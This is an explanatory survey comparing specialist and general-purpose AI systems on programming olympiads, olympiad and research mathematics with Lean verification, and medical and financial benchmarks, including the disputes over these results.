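At the live contest in 2024, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty randomly chosen programs would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. So o1-ioi had written enough good programs to win gold, but its selection procedure couldn't reliably find them in 50 tries.

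### How o3 replaced the procedure

OpenAI then tested o3, a later reasoning model, on the same six problems without dividing them into subtasks. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,024 programs. OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write, without first clustering the programs.

| System | Codeforces rating | Codeforces percentile | IOI 2024, 50 submissions | IOI 2024, 10,000 submissions |
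|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | – | – |
| o1-ioi without its selection procedure | 1807 | 93rd | 156 (random choice) | 362.14 |
| o1-ioi with its selection procedure | 2214 | 98th | 213 | – |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th | 395.64 | – |

OpenAI gave no score for o3 with the relaxed limit, but o3 won gold without it. o3's Codeforces rating is 510 points higher than o1-ioi's, so it should finish above o1-ioi in about 95% of contests. OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the site's top 200 active users, though the best users still solved more problems than it did.

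o3 did well partly because it had learned to check its own work. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, and compared its output on small inputs with that of the faster program it planned to submit. In one published example, o3 generated ten random strings of up to four letters, ran both programs on three queries about each string, and looked for mismatches. This reduced the risk of submitting a program with a hidden mistake.

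OpenAI's engineers didn't program this habit, and they write that such strategies "emerged naturally" from reinforcement learning. Most likely, a model that can run code sometimes tests its program before answering, and training strengthens the habit because tested programs score higher. But o3 probably didn't invent the method. Human contestants have written about it for years under the name "stress testing", so o3 may well have picked up the idea in pretraining and learned from its rewards when to use it.

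In the Codeforces tests, o3 still relied on some selection from outside the model. A learned scoring function ranked 1,162 programs per problem, and o3 could submit ten. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 were correct, so ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct one first.

### How much of the gain came from generality

The most controlled comparison in OpenAI's paper supports specialising when the goal is the best possible contest system built on o1. o1 and o1-ioi began as the same model, but specialisation gave o1-ioi a Codeforces rating 541 points higher than o1's. Extra training on code added 134 of those points, and choosing better among the finished programs added the other 407.

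The comparison between o1-ioi and o3 is much less controlled. OpenAI says it trained o3 with significantly more computation than o1. The version of o3 that attempted the olympiad problems was also newer than the one in the Codeforces tests and had more recent training data. The olympiad took place after the cutoff for that data, and OpenAI searched the data for the problems as a further check. Contest programming was also part of o3's development. OpenAI used Codeforces problems to monitor its progress during training, and its reinforcement learning almost certainly included a great deal of automatically graded code.

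OpenAI also ran the comparison itself after the contest, and it had an interest in showing that its newer model needed less engineering. The o1-ioi team had only one live attempt.

OpenAI can credit its general method with removing the contest-specific procedure. The engineers no longer had to work out how to exploit subtasks or which clusters to try first, and the score still rose by 183 points. This supports the claim about general methods if "most straightforward" means needing the least knowledge of the field. Many of o3's skills also carried over to ordinary software work. On 500 repair tasks from real software projects, it beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points without using contest tactics.

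The 183 points don't show whether training on mathematics or science made o3 a better programmer, or whether using the same computation only for programming would have produced an even stronger system. They also don't show how o3 would have scored with o1-ioi's selection procedure. If the procedure had added many points, hand-built strategy would still have been useful, though no longer necessary for gold.

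### The contests of 2025

OpenAI entered the 2025 programming olympiad with a group of general-purpose reasoning models, none of them trained for the contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025). A light scaffold used another model and a simple rule to choose among their answers. The system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants. Its best model had just reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI used it unchanged.

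At the ICPC World Finals that September, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, including one that no human team solved. OpenAI again used general-purpose models. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems. An experimental model chose which answers to submit and solved the last problem on the ninth attempt. The eight failed attempts would have added 160 minutes of penalty time for a human team, but the ICPC ranks teams first by the number of problems solved, so the penalty would not have changed who placed first.

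Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the system had no custom harness and that the company trained none of its models specifically for the ICPC. The models could still have practised on thousands of problems from older contests. The 2025 systems were general-purpose, but their developer had a strong incentive to make them good at code.

### The contests of 2026

The ICPC has yet to hold its 2026 finals. ICPCNews first announced them for November, but ICPC now lists them for April 2027.

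In July 2026, OpenAI entered both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, an event it sponsored. One division asks for exact solutions to algorithmic problems, and the other for the best possible result on an open-ended task. A year earlier, an OpenAI model had come second in the open-ended division, and Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) notes that the company's models weren't yet good enough for the algorithmic one. OpenAI's system won both in 2026. It solved all five algorithmic problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. Przemysław Dębiak, who had won in 2025, guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its open-ended result.

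The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* describes the system as a model comparable to the general-purpose product GPT-5.6, with a small harness that let it use more computation. That makes the system mostly general-purpose, though OpenAI hasn't said exactly what the harness did.

The best result for a specialist system came in August. Ficek and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA ran a contest system on the 2026 olympiad problems during the event, with the same time and submission limits as the students and no internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The top student, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, which Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also reports. Unlike the students, the system had up to 760 graphics processors, and the olympiad didn't supervise its run.

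NVIDIA's system was a general model fine-tuned on worked solutions to contest problems. For each problem, it wrote 200 programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the scores to guide the next round. It ran five rounds, writing 1,000 programs in the last and using extra testing to choose among them. These last-round changes were designed for the live contest but may have added little. Five later runs of the standard procedure averaged 521.72, and the best scored 545.8.

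NVIDIA's smaller models allow a closer comparison between broad and narrow training than OpenAI's do. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) presents a model of 30 billion parameters that NVIDIA trained across several fields, and which reached gold level at the 2025 mathematics and informatics olympiads and the ICPC. Nano-CC has the same size and the same pretrained ancestor, but Ficek and colleagues gave it further training only on contest programming. They tested these models and several larger ones with a single attempt per problem:

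| Model | Further training only on contests | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | no | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | no | 37.2% | 42.0% | 45.6% |
| Nano-CC | yes | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | no | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Ultra-CC | yes | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | no | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

Nano-CC beat its broader relative on all three tests. It also beat Nemotron-3-Ultra on the olympiad problems, although Ultra uses about 18 times as many parameters for each word piece. Concentrating on contests therefore helped the small model, but part of its advantage may come from learning from 1.2 million solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger general-purpose model.

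Specialising helped the larger Ultra model less. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose Chinese model, did better than all of NVIDIA's specialists. NVIDIA used GLM-5.2 to write the training solutions for its live system, and the resulting model scored 59.4% on the 2025 olympiad with single attempts, below GLM-5.2's 66.0%. Running GLM-5.2 in the same five-round procedure would show whether the fine-tuning was worth doing.

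By the end of October, general-purpose models had passed the specialist's score. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on three years of olympiad problems, including 2026. Both worked inside OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, and got no scores from the judge, so they had to decide when a program was finished. Vals AI says the 2026 problems came out after developers had trained these models, but outsiders can't confirm this. The test also took place after the contest, whereas NVIDIA ran its system live. NVIDIA's specialist may therefore have been the first AI system to outscore every student at an informatics olympiad, as its developers believe, but general-purpose systems had already beaten the best humans at the ICPC and AtCoder.

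## Olympiad and research mathematics

Software can grade a contest program by running it. A mathematical proof is harder to grade, because mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language and only another expert can check them. In 2024 the strongest AI systems avoided this by using formal languages, in which a computer can verify every step. A year later, general-purpose models did better than those systems while working in plain English. By late 2026 their developers were announcing solutions to some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and formal languages became important again because people couldn't check the proofs fast enough.

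### AlphaGeometry 2

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points, and they must prove their answers. DeepMind tested two specialist systems on the 2024 problems.

AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. Its symbolic engine derives new facts from rules that people wrote, such as the rule that angles standing on the same arc of a circle are equal. Hard proofs often need an extra point or line, which the engine can't add to the diagram, so a language model supplies it. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a cycle in which the engine derives everything it can and the model then proposes a new point, repeating until the engine reaches the conclusion. For the 2024 geometry problem, the model proposed a point that formed a right angle with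 two points already in the figure. This created several pairs of similar triangles, and the system finished its proof in 19 seconds.

Hand-written methods can do much of this work without learning. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, tested Wu's method, a technique from the 1970s that turns geometry into algebra. For example, to show that a triangle drawn in a semicircle has a right angle, one can place the ends of the diameter at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the third corner at (x, y). The corner lies on the circle if x² + y² − 1 = 0, and its angle is a right angle if (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0. These are the same equation, so the theorem is true. Harder problems need more algebra, but the procedure is just as mechanical. Together with other rule-based methods, Wu's method solved 21 of 30 olympiad problems on a laptop. The first AlphaGeometry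 had solved 25 of them, and adding Wu's method raised that to 27.

AlphaGeometry 2 can only attempt problems that its formal language can express. Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, extended the language to cover 88% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. The system solved 84% of all these problems, up from 54%. It therefore solved about 95% of the problems it could express, and most of its failures were on problems that the language its designers had given it could not express.

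### AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof, DeepMind's other system, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. This is how Lean expresses the fact that adding two natural numbers gives the same result in either order:

`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` is the statement, and the part after it is the proof, which here just cites a fact from Lean's library. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if it establishes exactly that statement, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

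Lean therefore gives a learning system a reliable signal of success, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a pretrained language model coupled with AlphaZero's algorithm. The system searches over possible proof steps much as AlphaZero searched over moves, and it learns from each proof that Lean accepts. People have written too few Lean proofs to train on, so DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from natural language into Lean. Nature Asia reports that the translation produced 80 million formal statements. Even a mistranslated problem could be useful practice, since AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. During the contest, AlphaProof also trained on variations of each problem until it found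 a full solution.

The two systems solved four of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five students solved. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The proofs were graded by the mathematician Timothy Gowers and by Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee. But the systems worked under easier conditions than the students. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, and people first had to translate the problems into formal language. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, and Nature Asia notes that AlphaProof's developers acknowledged limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

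AlphaProof's design is much less specialised than AlphaGeometry's. Its learning algorithm was developed for board games and its language model came from general pretraining, so it was specialised mostly by being restricted to Lean.

### The gold medals of 2025

In 2025, general-purpose language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit.

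*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs by the same criteria as the students'. The coordinators confirmed that the solutions were correct but didn't examine the system behind them. OpenAI had three former olympiad medallists grade its proofs instead. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that OpenAI also announced its score earlier than the organisers had asked companies to.

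Google disclosed that it gave Gemini additional reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, access to a collection of high-quality solutions, and general hints on how to approach olympiad problems. OpenAI's researchers, quoted by Willison, said their model used no tools and that they hadn't trained it specifically for the olympiad. Outsiders can't check how much other mathematics the model's training included.

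Formal provers also did well that year. ByteDance's Seed-Prover earned a silver-level 30 points during the contest and completed a fifth proof afterwards. The start-up Harmonic announced that its system, Aristotle, had also proved five of the six problems.

| System | Year | Kind of system | Problems solved | Language of the proofs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | specialist | 4 | formal | up to 3 days |
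| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | general-purpose, with extra mathematical training | 5 | ordinary | 4.5 hours per session |
| OpenAI's experimental model | 2025 | general-purpose | 5 | ordinary | 4.5 hours per session |
| Seed-Prover | 2025 | specialist | 4, plus 1 later | formal | 3 days for the first 4 |
| Aristotle | 2025 | specialist | 5 | formal | – |

The general-purpose models didn't solve more problems than the best specialist, but they worked faster than Seed-Prover, and nobody had to translate the problems or build a geometry engine for them. None of these systems was superhuman, since five students got full marks and no AI system in the table solved the sixth problem of 2025.

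### From test questions to open problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a harder benchmark whose problems have definite answers that software can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

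The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of the problems across FrontierMath, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems. If a similar share of the old Tier 4 was faulty, and no solver could have scored on those problems, a perfect solver would still have got about 58%, so most of the rise must be real. But a correct final answer doesn't require a complete proof, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about research.

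Early claims that AI had solved research problems were unreliable. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of a website on Erdős problems didn't know about. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, which OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes as ten specialised research problems that the mathematicians had already solved. OpenAI tried all ten, but Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several submitted solutions that had first seemed credible.

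The first widely accepted success came in May. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among n points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero. TensorFeed reports that Gowers and Will Sawin of Princeton verified the result, and that Sawin showed δ could be 0.014. It also reports that OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model with no search tools made for the problem.

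In August, OpenAI published ten more results, from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Quartz (2026) reports that each problem had been open for at least ten years and that OpenAI released complete Lean proofs. Mathematicians still objected to how OpenAI presented the work, and Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes the model as far behind people in academic rigour.

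In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Until the dispute is resolved, the result is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

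### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

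OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a published result. If failed attempts used as much of this computing as successful ones, each result took about 33 hours of it rather than three. That is still very little by the standards of mathematical research. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model.

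One of the most important results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the points where the zeta function equals zero. The nontrivial zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that it is always exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin sliver at the edge of this strip. The OpenAI paper excludes any real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, any below 1/8. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. With the new limit, the number of primes below x differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, that is about 10^14, whereas the full hypothesis would give about 10^8.

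This result has received unusually thorough checks. Leech and colleagues report that it has a Lean proof, which someone else has rerun, and that the formal statement is only nine lines long. OpenAI also released a human-edited proof of a weaker limit, 11/12. According to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, said in October that he believed the edited proof was correct. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) adds that human experts have unpacked the proof.

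The other manuscripts vary widely. OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more. These 17 papers are about 2% of the total, but that count covers only faults found in the first few days.

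The risk of error is higher because some of the papers rely on others. One manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three had an independent 90% chance of being right, the conclusion would have about a 73% chance of being proved.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, a figure Infobae still gave in late November. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he thinks some of the unformalised proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even so, the release probably shows superhuman ability at finding proofs, because specialists had failed for years to solve many of the problems, and hundreds of the results have passed or seem likely to pass scrutiny. Several mathematicians suspect that the model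 chose some of the questions itself, which could make some of the other results less impressive than they look.

### What a Lean proof doesn't guarantee

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. In Lean, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, as does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy one. A proof can also rest on extra assumptions, called axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that OpenAI's August release listed the axioms used and 12 main statements, so a reader could check those instead of 249 pages.

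Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but Lean hasn't checked the argument in the paper.

Experts can also accept a formal proof and disagree about what it achieves. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Proving its existence is part of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five physicists accepted the Lean proof in November, although Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying they did not "claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page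 written version. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. If he is right, the proof could be correct without solving that part of the problem.

Verifying a proof in Lean doesn't ensure that anyone understands it. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human understood it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for much of her career and found much of the text unclear.

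On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he published 17 million lines of Lean but no ordinary paper. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it, and all of them accepted it. Lean's main library has long contained a short statement of the hypothesis to compare against, so checking that he proved the right statement should be much easier than following the proof. But the proof was joint work by an expert and a model, and outsiders don't know how much Alpöge contributed.

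### How general the mathematical models are

Most of these systems count as general-purpose models. OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model also reached gold level in programming without changes, and Astra is a commercial product for many kinds of tasks. The model behind the October manuscripts is harder to classify because OpenAI hasn't released it or said how it was trained.

A company can train a model on every subject and still put a large share of its effort into mathematics, where software can check final answers and Lean can check whole formal proofs. Rewards from automatic checking don't fully explain the olympiad results, though, since software can't easily grade a proof written in English. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's gold medal, said the result had required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards.

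The results don't show that broad training made the models better at mathematics, because no company has published a comparison between a frontier model and one trained mainly on mathematics with the same total computation. The results also don't show that the ability extends far beyond mathematics. The newsletter *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

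The record better supports the claim that general-purpose models were the more straightforward method. Specialist systems reached silver first, but general-purpose models needed much less mathematical engineering to reach gold, and they were the first to solve a series of prominent open problems. A company already building a general model had little reason to start over with a system that could only prove theorems.

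### Combining models with formal checkers

Specialist provers still have one clear advantage in that nobody has to trust the model. A proof in ordinary language can contain a persuasive mistake that is hard to find, such as the sign error in the October release. A Lean prover may fail to find a proof, but Lean's kernel won't accept an invalid one unless the kernel itself has a bug.

General-purpose models can now get much of the same benefit by writing Lean themselves. OpenAI reported that its model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and 17 more to formalise and check it, so verifying the formal theorem added less than a fifth to the time. Verification may be harder in other cases, since OpenAI released more than half of its October results without complete Lean proofs.

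Some specialist systems have become more like the general models. Aristotle drafts arguments in ordinary language, breaks them into smaller claims and searches for a Lean proof of each, with a separate solver for geometry. In both kinds of system, a language model generates the ideas and a program designed by people checks whether the proof is valid. Both also use Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that volunteers wrote in Lean over many years. DeepMind has said that AlphaProof would have been impossible without the contributors to Lean and Mathlib, much as AlphaFold depended on the Protein Data Bank.

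## Language models trained for medicine and finance

Software can't check a diagnosis or an investment decision the way it can run a contest program or verify a Lean proof. But medicine and finance have enormous amounts of specialist text, much of it private. Several companies expected a language model trained on this text to do better than a larger model trained on general text.

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

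Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, described its own 50-billion-parameter language model in *BloombergGPT* (2023). It assembled about 708 billion word pieces of training text, of which 363 billion (51%) came from financial sources such as news, company filings and press releases. *FinGPT* (2023) estimates that training the model cost $2.67 million.

Bloomberg tested its model on five public financial tasks, 12 internal ones and 42 general ones, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025). The model averaged 62.5 on the public financial tasks. BLOOM, the best of the openly available general models, averaged 54.4 with more than three times as many parameters. Training on financial text helped at that scale.

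But OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before Bloomberg published its paper. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), written partly by researchers at the bank JPMorgan, compared the two. These are the scores out of 100, with at most 20 worked examples in the prompt:

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news is positive or negative | 51 | 86 |
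| Classifying headlines about gold prices | 82 | 86 |
| Answering a series of questions about company reports | 43 | 76 |
| Finding names of people, companies and places in financial agreements | 61 | 57 |

Finding names was the only task on which GPT-4 scored lower than the large model trained on financial text. Financial training probably doesn't explain that result, because GPT-NeoX, a general model with 20 billion parameters, also scored 61. Small models trained on labelled examples of a single task did better than both GPT-4 and the financial model, scoring over 90 on the headlines and over 80 on the names.

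The comparison also doesn't show that general text is better value. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, or about 40 times the estimate for BloombergGPT. Outsiders couldn't use BloombergGPT, so nobody could compare the models on Bloomberg's 12 internal tasks, where the company's private data might have helped most.

### Med-PaLM 2 and Medprompt

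Google trained language models for medicine. The first, Med-PaLM, scored 67.2% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that its successor, Med-PaLM 2, scored up to 86.5%. Physicians compared written answers to 1,066 questions from consumers, and on eight of nine criteria they preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other physicians.

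Google had made three changes at once: a stronger base model, fine-tuning on medical material, and a prompting method in which the model drafts several answers, reads them, and writes a final one. The rise of 19 percentage points therefore doesn't measure the effect of the medical training alone.

Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, replied in November 2023 with *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* They left GPT-4 unchanged and put it in a three-step scaffold called Medprompt.

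1. Software searches a bank of practice questions with known answers for those most similar to the new question, and puts them in the prompt.
2. The prompt also includes step-by-step reasoning for each practice question. GPT-4 wrote this reasoning itself in advance, and the software kept it only if it led to the correct answer.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and the software takes the most common answer. If the model tends to favour whichever option comes first, shuffling spreads that bias over several options, so it mostly cancels out.

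With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, a 27% reduction in errors. Medprompt needed about a tenth as many model calls as Med-PaLM 2 and set the best score on all nine medical datasets tested. Nori and colleagues stress that their method uses no medical expertise. But it does use medical practice questions with answers, so it adapts a general model with few resources, and its results don't prove that the model needs no adapting.

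Both comparisons are now dated. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did better without Medprompt's steps than GPT-4 did with them. The improved general model made the scaffold unnecessary, much as o3 made the selection procedure unnecessary in programming contests.

### The dispute over OpenEvidence

Doctors now use commercial tools made for clinical work. OpenEvidence answers medical questions with references to published research, and UpToDate Expert AI draws on a reference work that many hospitals use. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared both with three general-purpose models on 500 MedQA questions and 500 prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians.

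*Nature Medicine* published a new version of the study in June 2026, with newer general models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives its scores, which appear here beside those of December 2025:

| System | MedQA, 2025 | MedQA, 2026 | HealthBench, 2025 | HealthBench, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, then GPT-5.2 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 97.0 | 88.0 |
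| Gemini 3 Pro, then 3.1 Pro | 94.6 | 97.4 | 90.5 | 79.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 87.7 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 89.6 | 74.3 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 88.4 | 75.2 | 61.3 |

The MedQA gap is small for some models. In the 2026 version, Claude answered only three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence. The clinical tools' MedQA scores are identical in the two versions, which suggests that the researchers compared newer general models with answers they had collected from the clinical tools in 2025. The HealthBench gap is much larger, but AI models graded those answers. In the first version, the only grader was GPT-4.1, whose developer also made the benchmark and the winning model.

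For the 2026 version, the researchers added 100 real questions that physicians had asked language models, and 12 physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. The general models did best again, while the clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the reaction. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, saying that the researchers had wanted access to its software for a competing product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests. His disclosures include consulting work for Google and shares in three companies. UpToDate complained that nobody could reproduce the sample of real questions, because the researchers had released only some of them.

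*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) soon reached the opposite result. In this study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties, again without knowing which system wrote each answer. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, with ties counting as neither. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence's lead was largest for source quality, where it scored +38.8.

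OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection for this study, ran the survey and paid the physicians, but none of the researchers worked for the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing the systems' names. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of these had OpenEvidence accounts. The lead in accuracy was smaller among physicians without accounts, but it was still +22.6.

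The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence's own users and report that the rival study took its real questions from a version of ChatGPT for organisations. In each study, the questions came from users of the kind of system that performed better. Doctors may well choose a tool to suit the question. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up drug doses but a general model for difficult cases.

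Different questions can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because they also disagree on HealthBench. When physicians compared HealthBench answers in pairs, OpenEvidence led with +14.1 for accuracy. AI grading doesn't fully explain the disagreement either, since the AI judges that Feng and colleagues tried also tended to rank OpenEvidence first. Perhaps scoring each answer against fixed criteria rewards different qualities from choosing the better of two answers. OpenEvidence also had nine months to improve its product after Vishwanath and colleagues first tested it.

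Neither study shows whether training on medical text works, because OpenEvidence and UpToDate haven't disclosed what their tools are built on. Either tool could be a general-purpose model with a good search engine for medical journals. If so, the studies compared two ways of using general models.

### From examination questions to patients

High MedQA scores may overstate how much general models know about medicine. With four options per question, a model that knew 87% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 90%. MedQA has also been public for years, so models may have seen the questions and answers in training. Spichak reports that peer reviewers raised this as a major limitation of the *Nature Medicine* study. Such exposure probably helps general models most, since their developers train them on so much of the web.

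Examination questions also leave out part of a doctor's job, because they state the problem and usually supply only the relevant facts. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on Chinese-language material that removed this help in stages: first multiple-choice questions about guidelines, then short cases with a stated question, and finally full laboratory reports with no stated problem.

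One of the laboratory reports concerns a patient with fatty liver disease. The model has to identify liver scarring as a risk and estimate that risk with a standard index, FIB-4. The index is the patient's age times the level of one liver enzyme (AST), divided by the product of the platelet count and the square root of the level of another enzyme (ALT). For a 60-year-old with an AST of 80, an ALT of 64 and a platelet count of 150, it is 60 × 80 / (150 × 8), or 4. Doctors commonly take a value above 2.67 as a sign of probable advanced scarring. A multiple-choice question could test knowledge of that threshold without testing whether the model would calculate the index unprompted.

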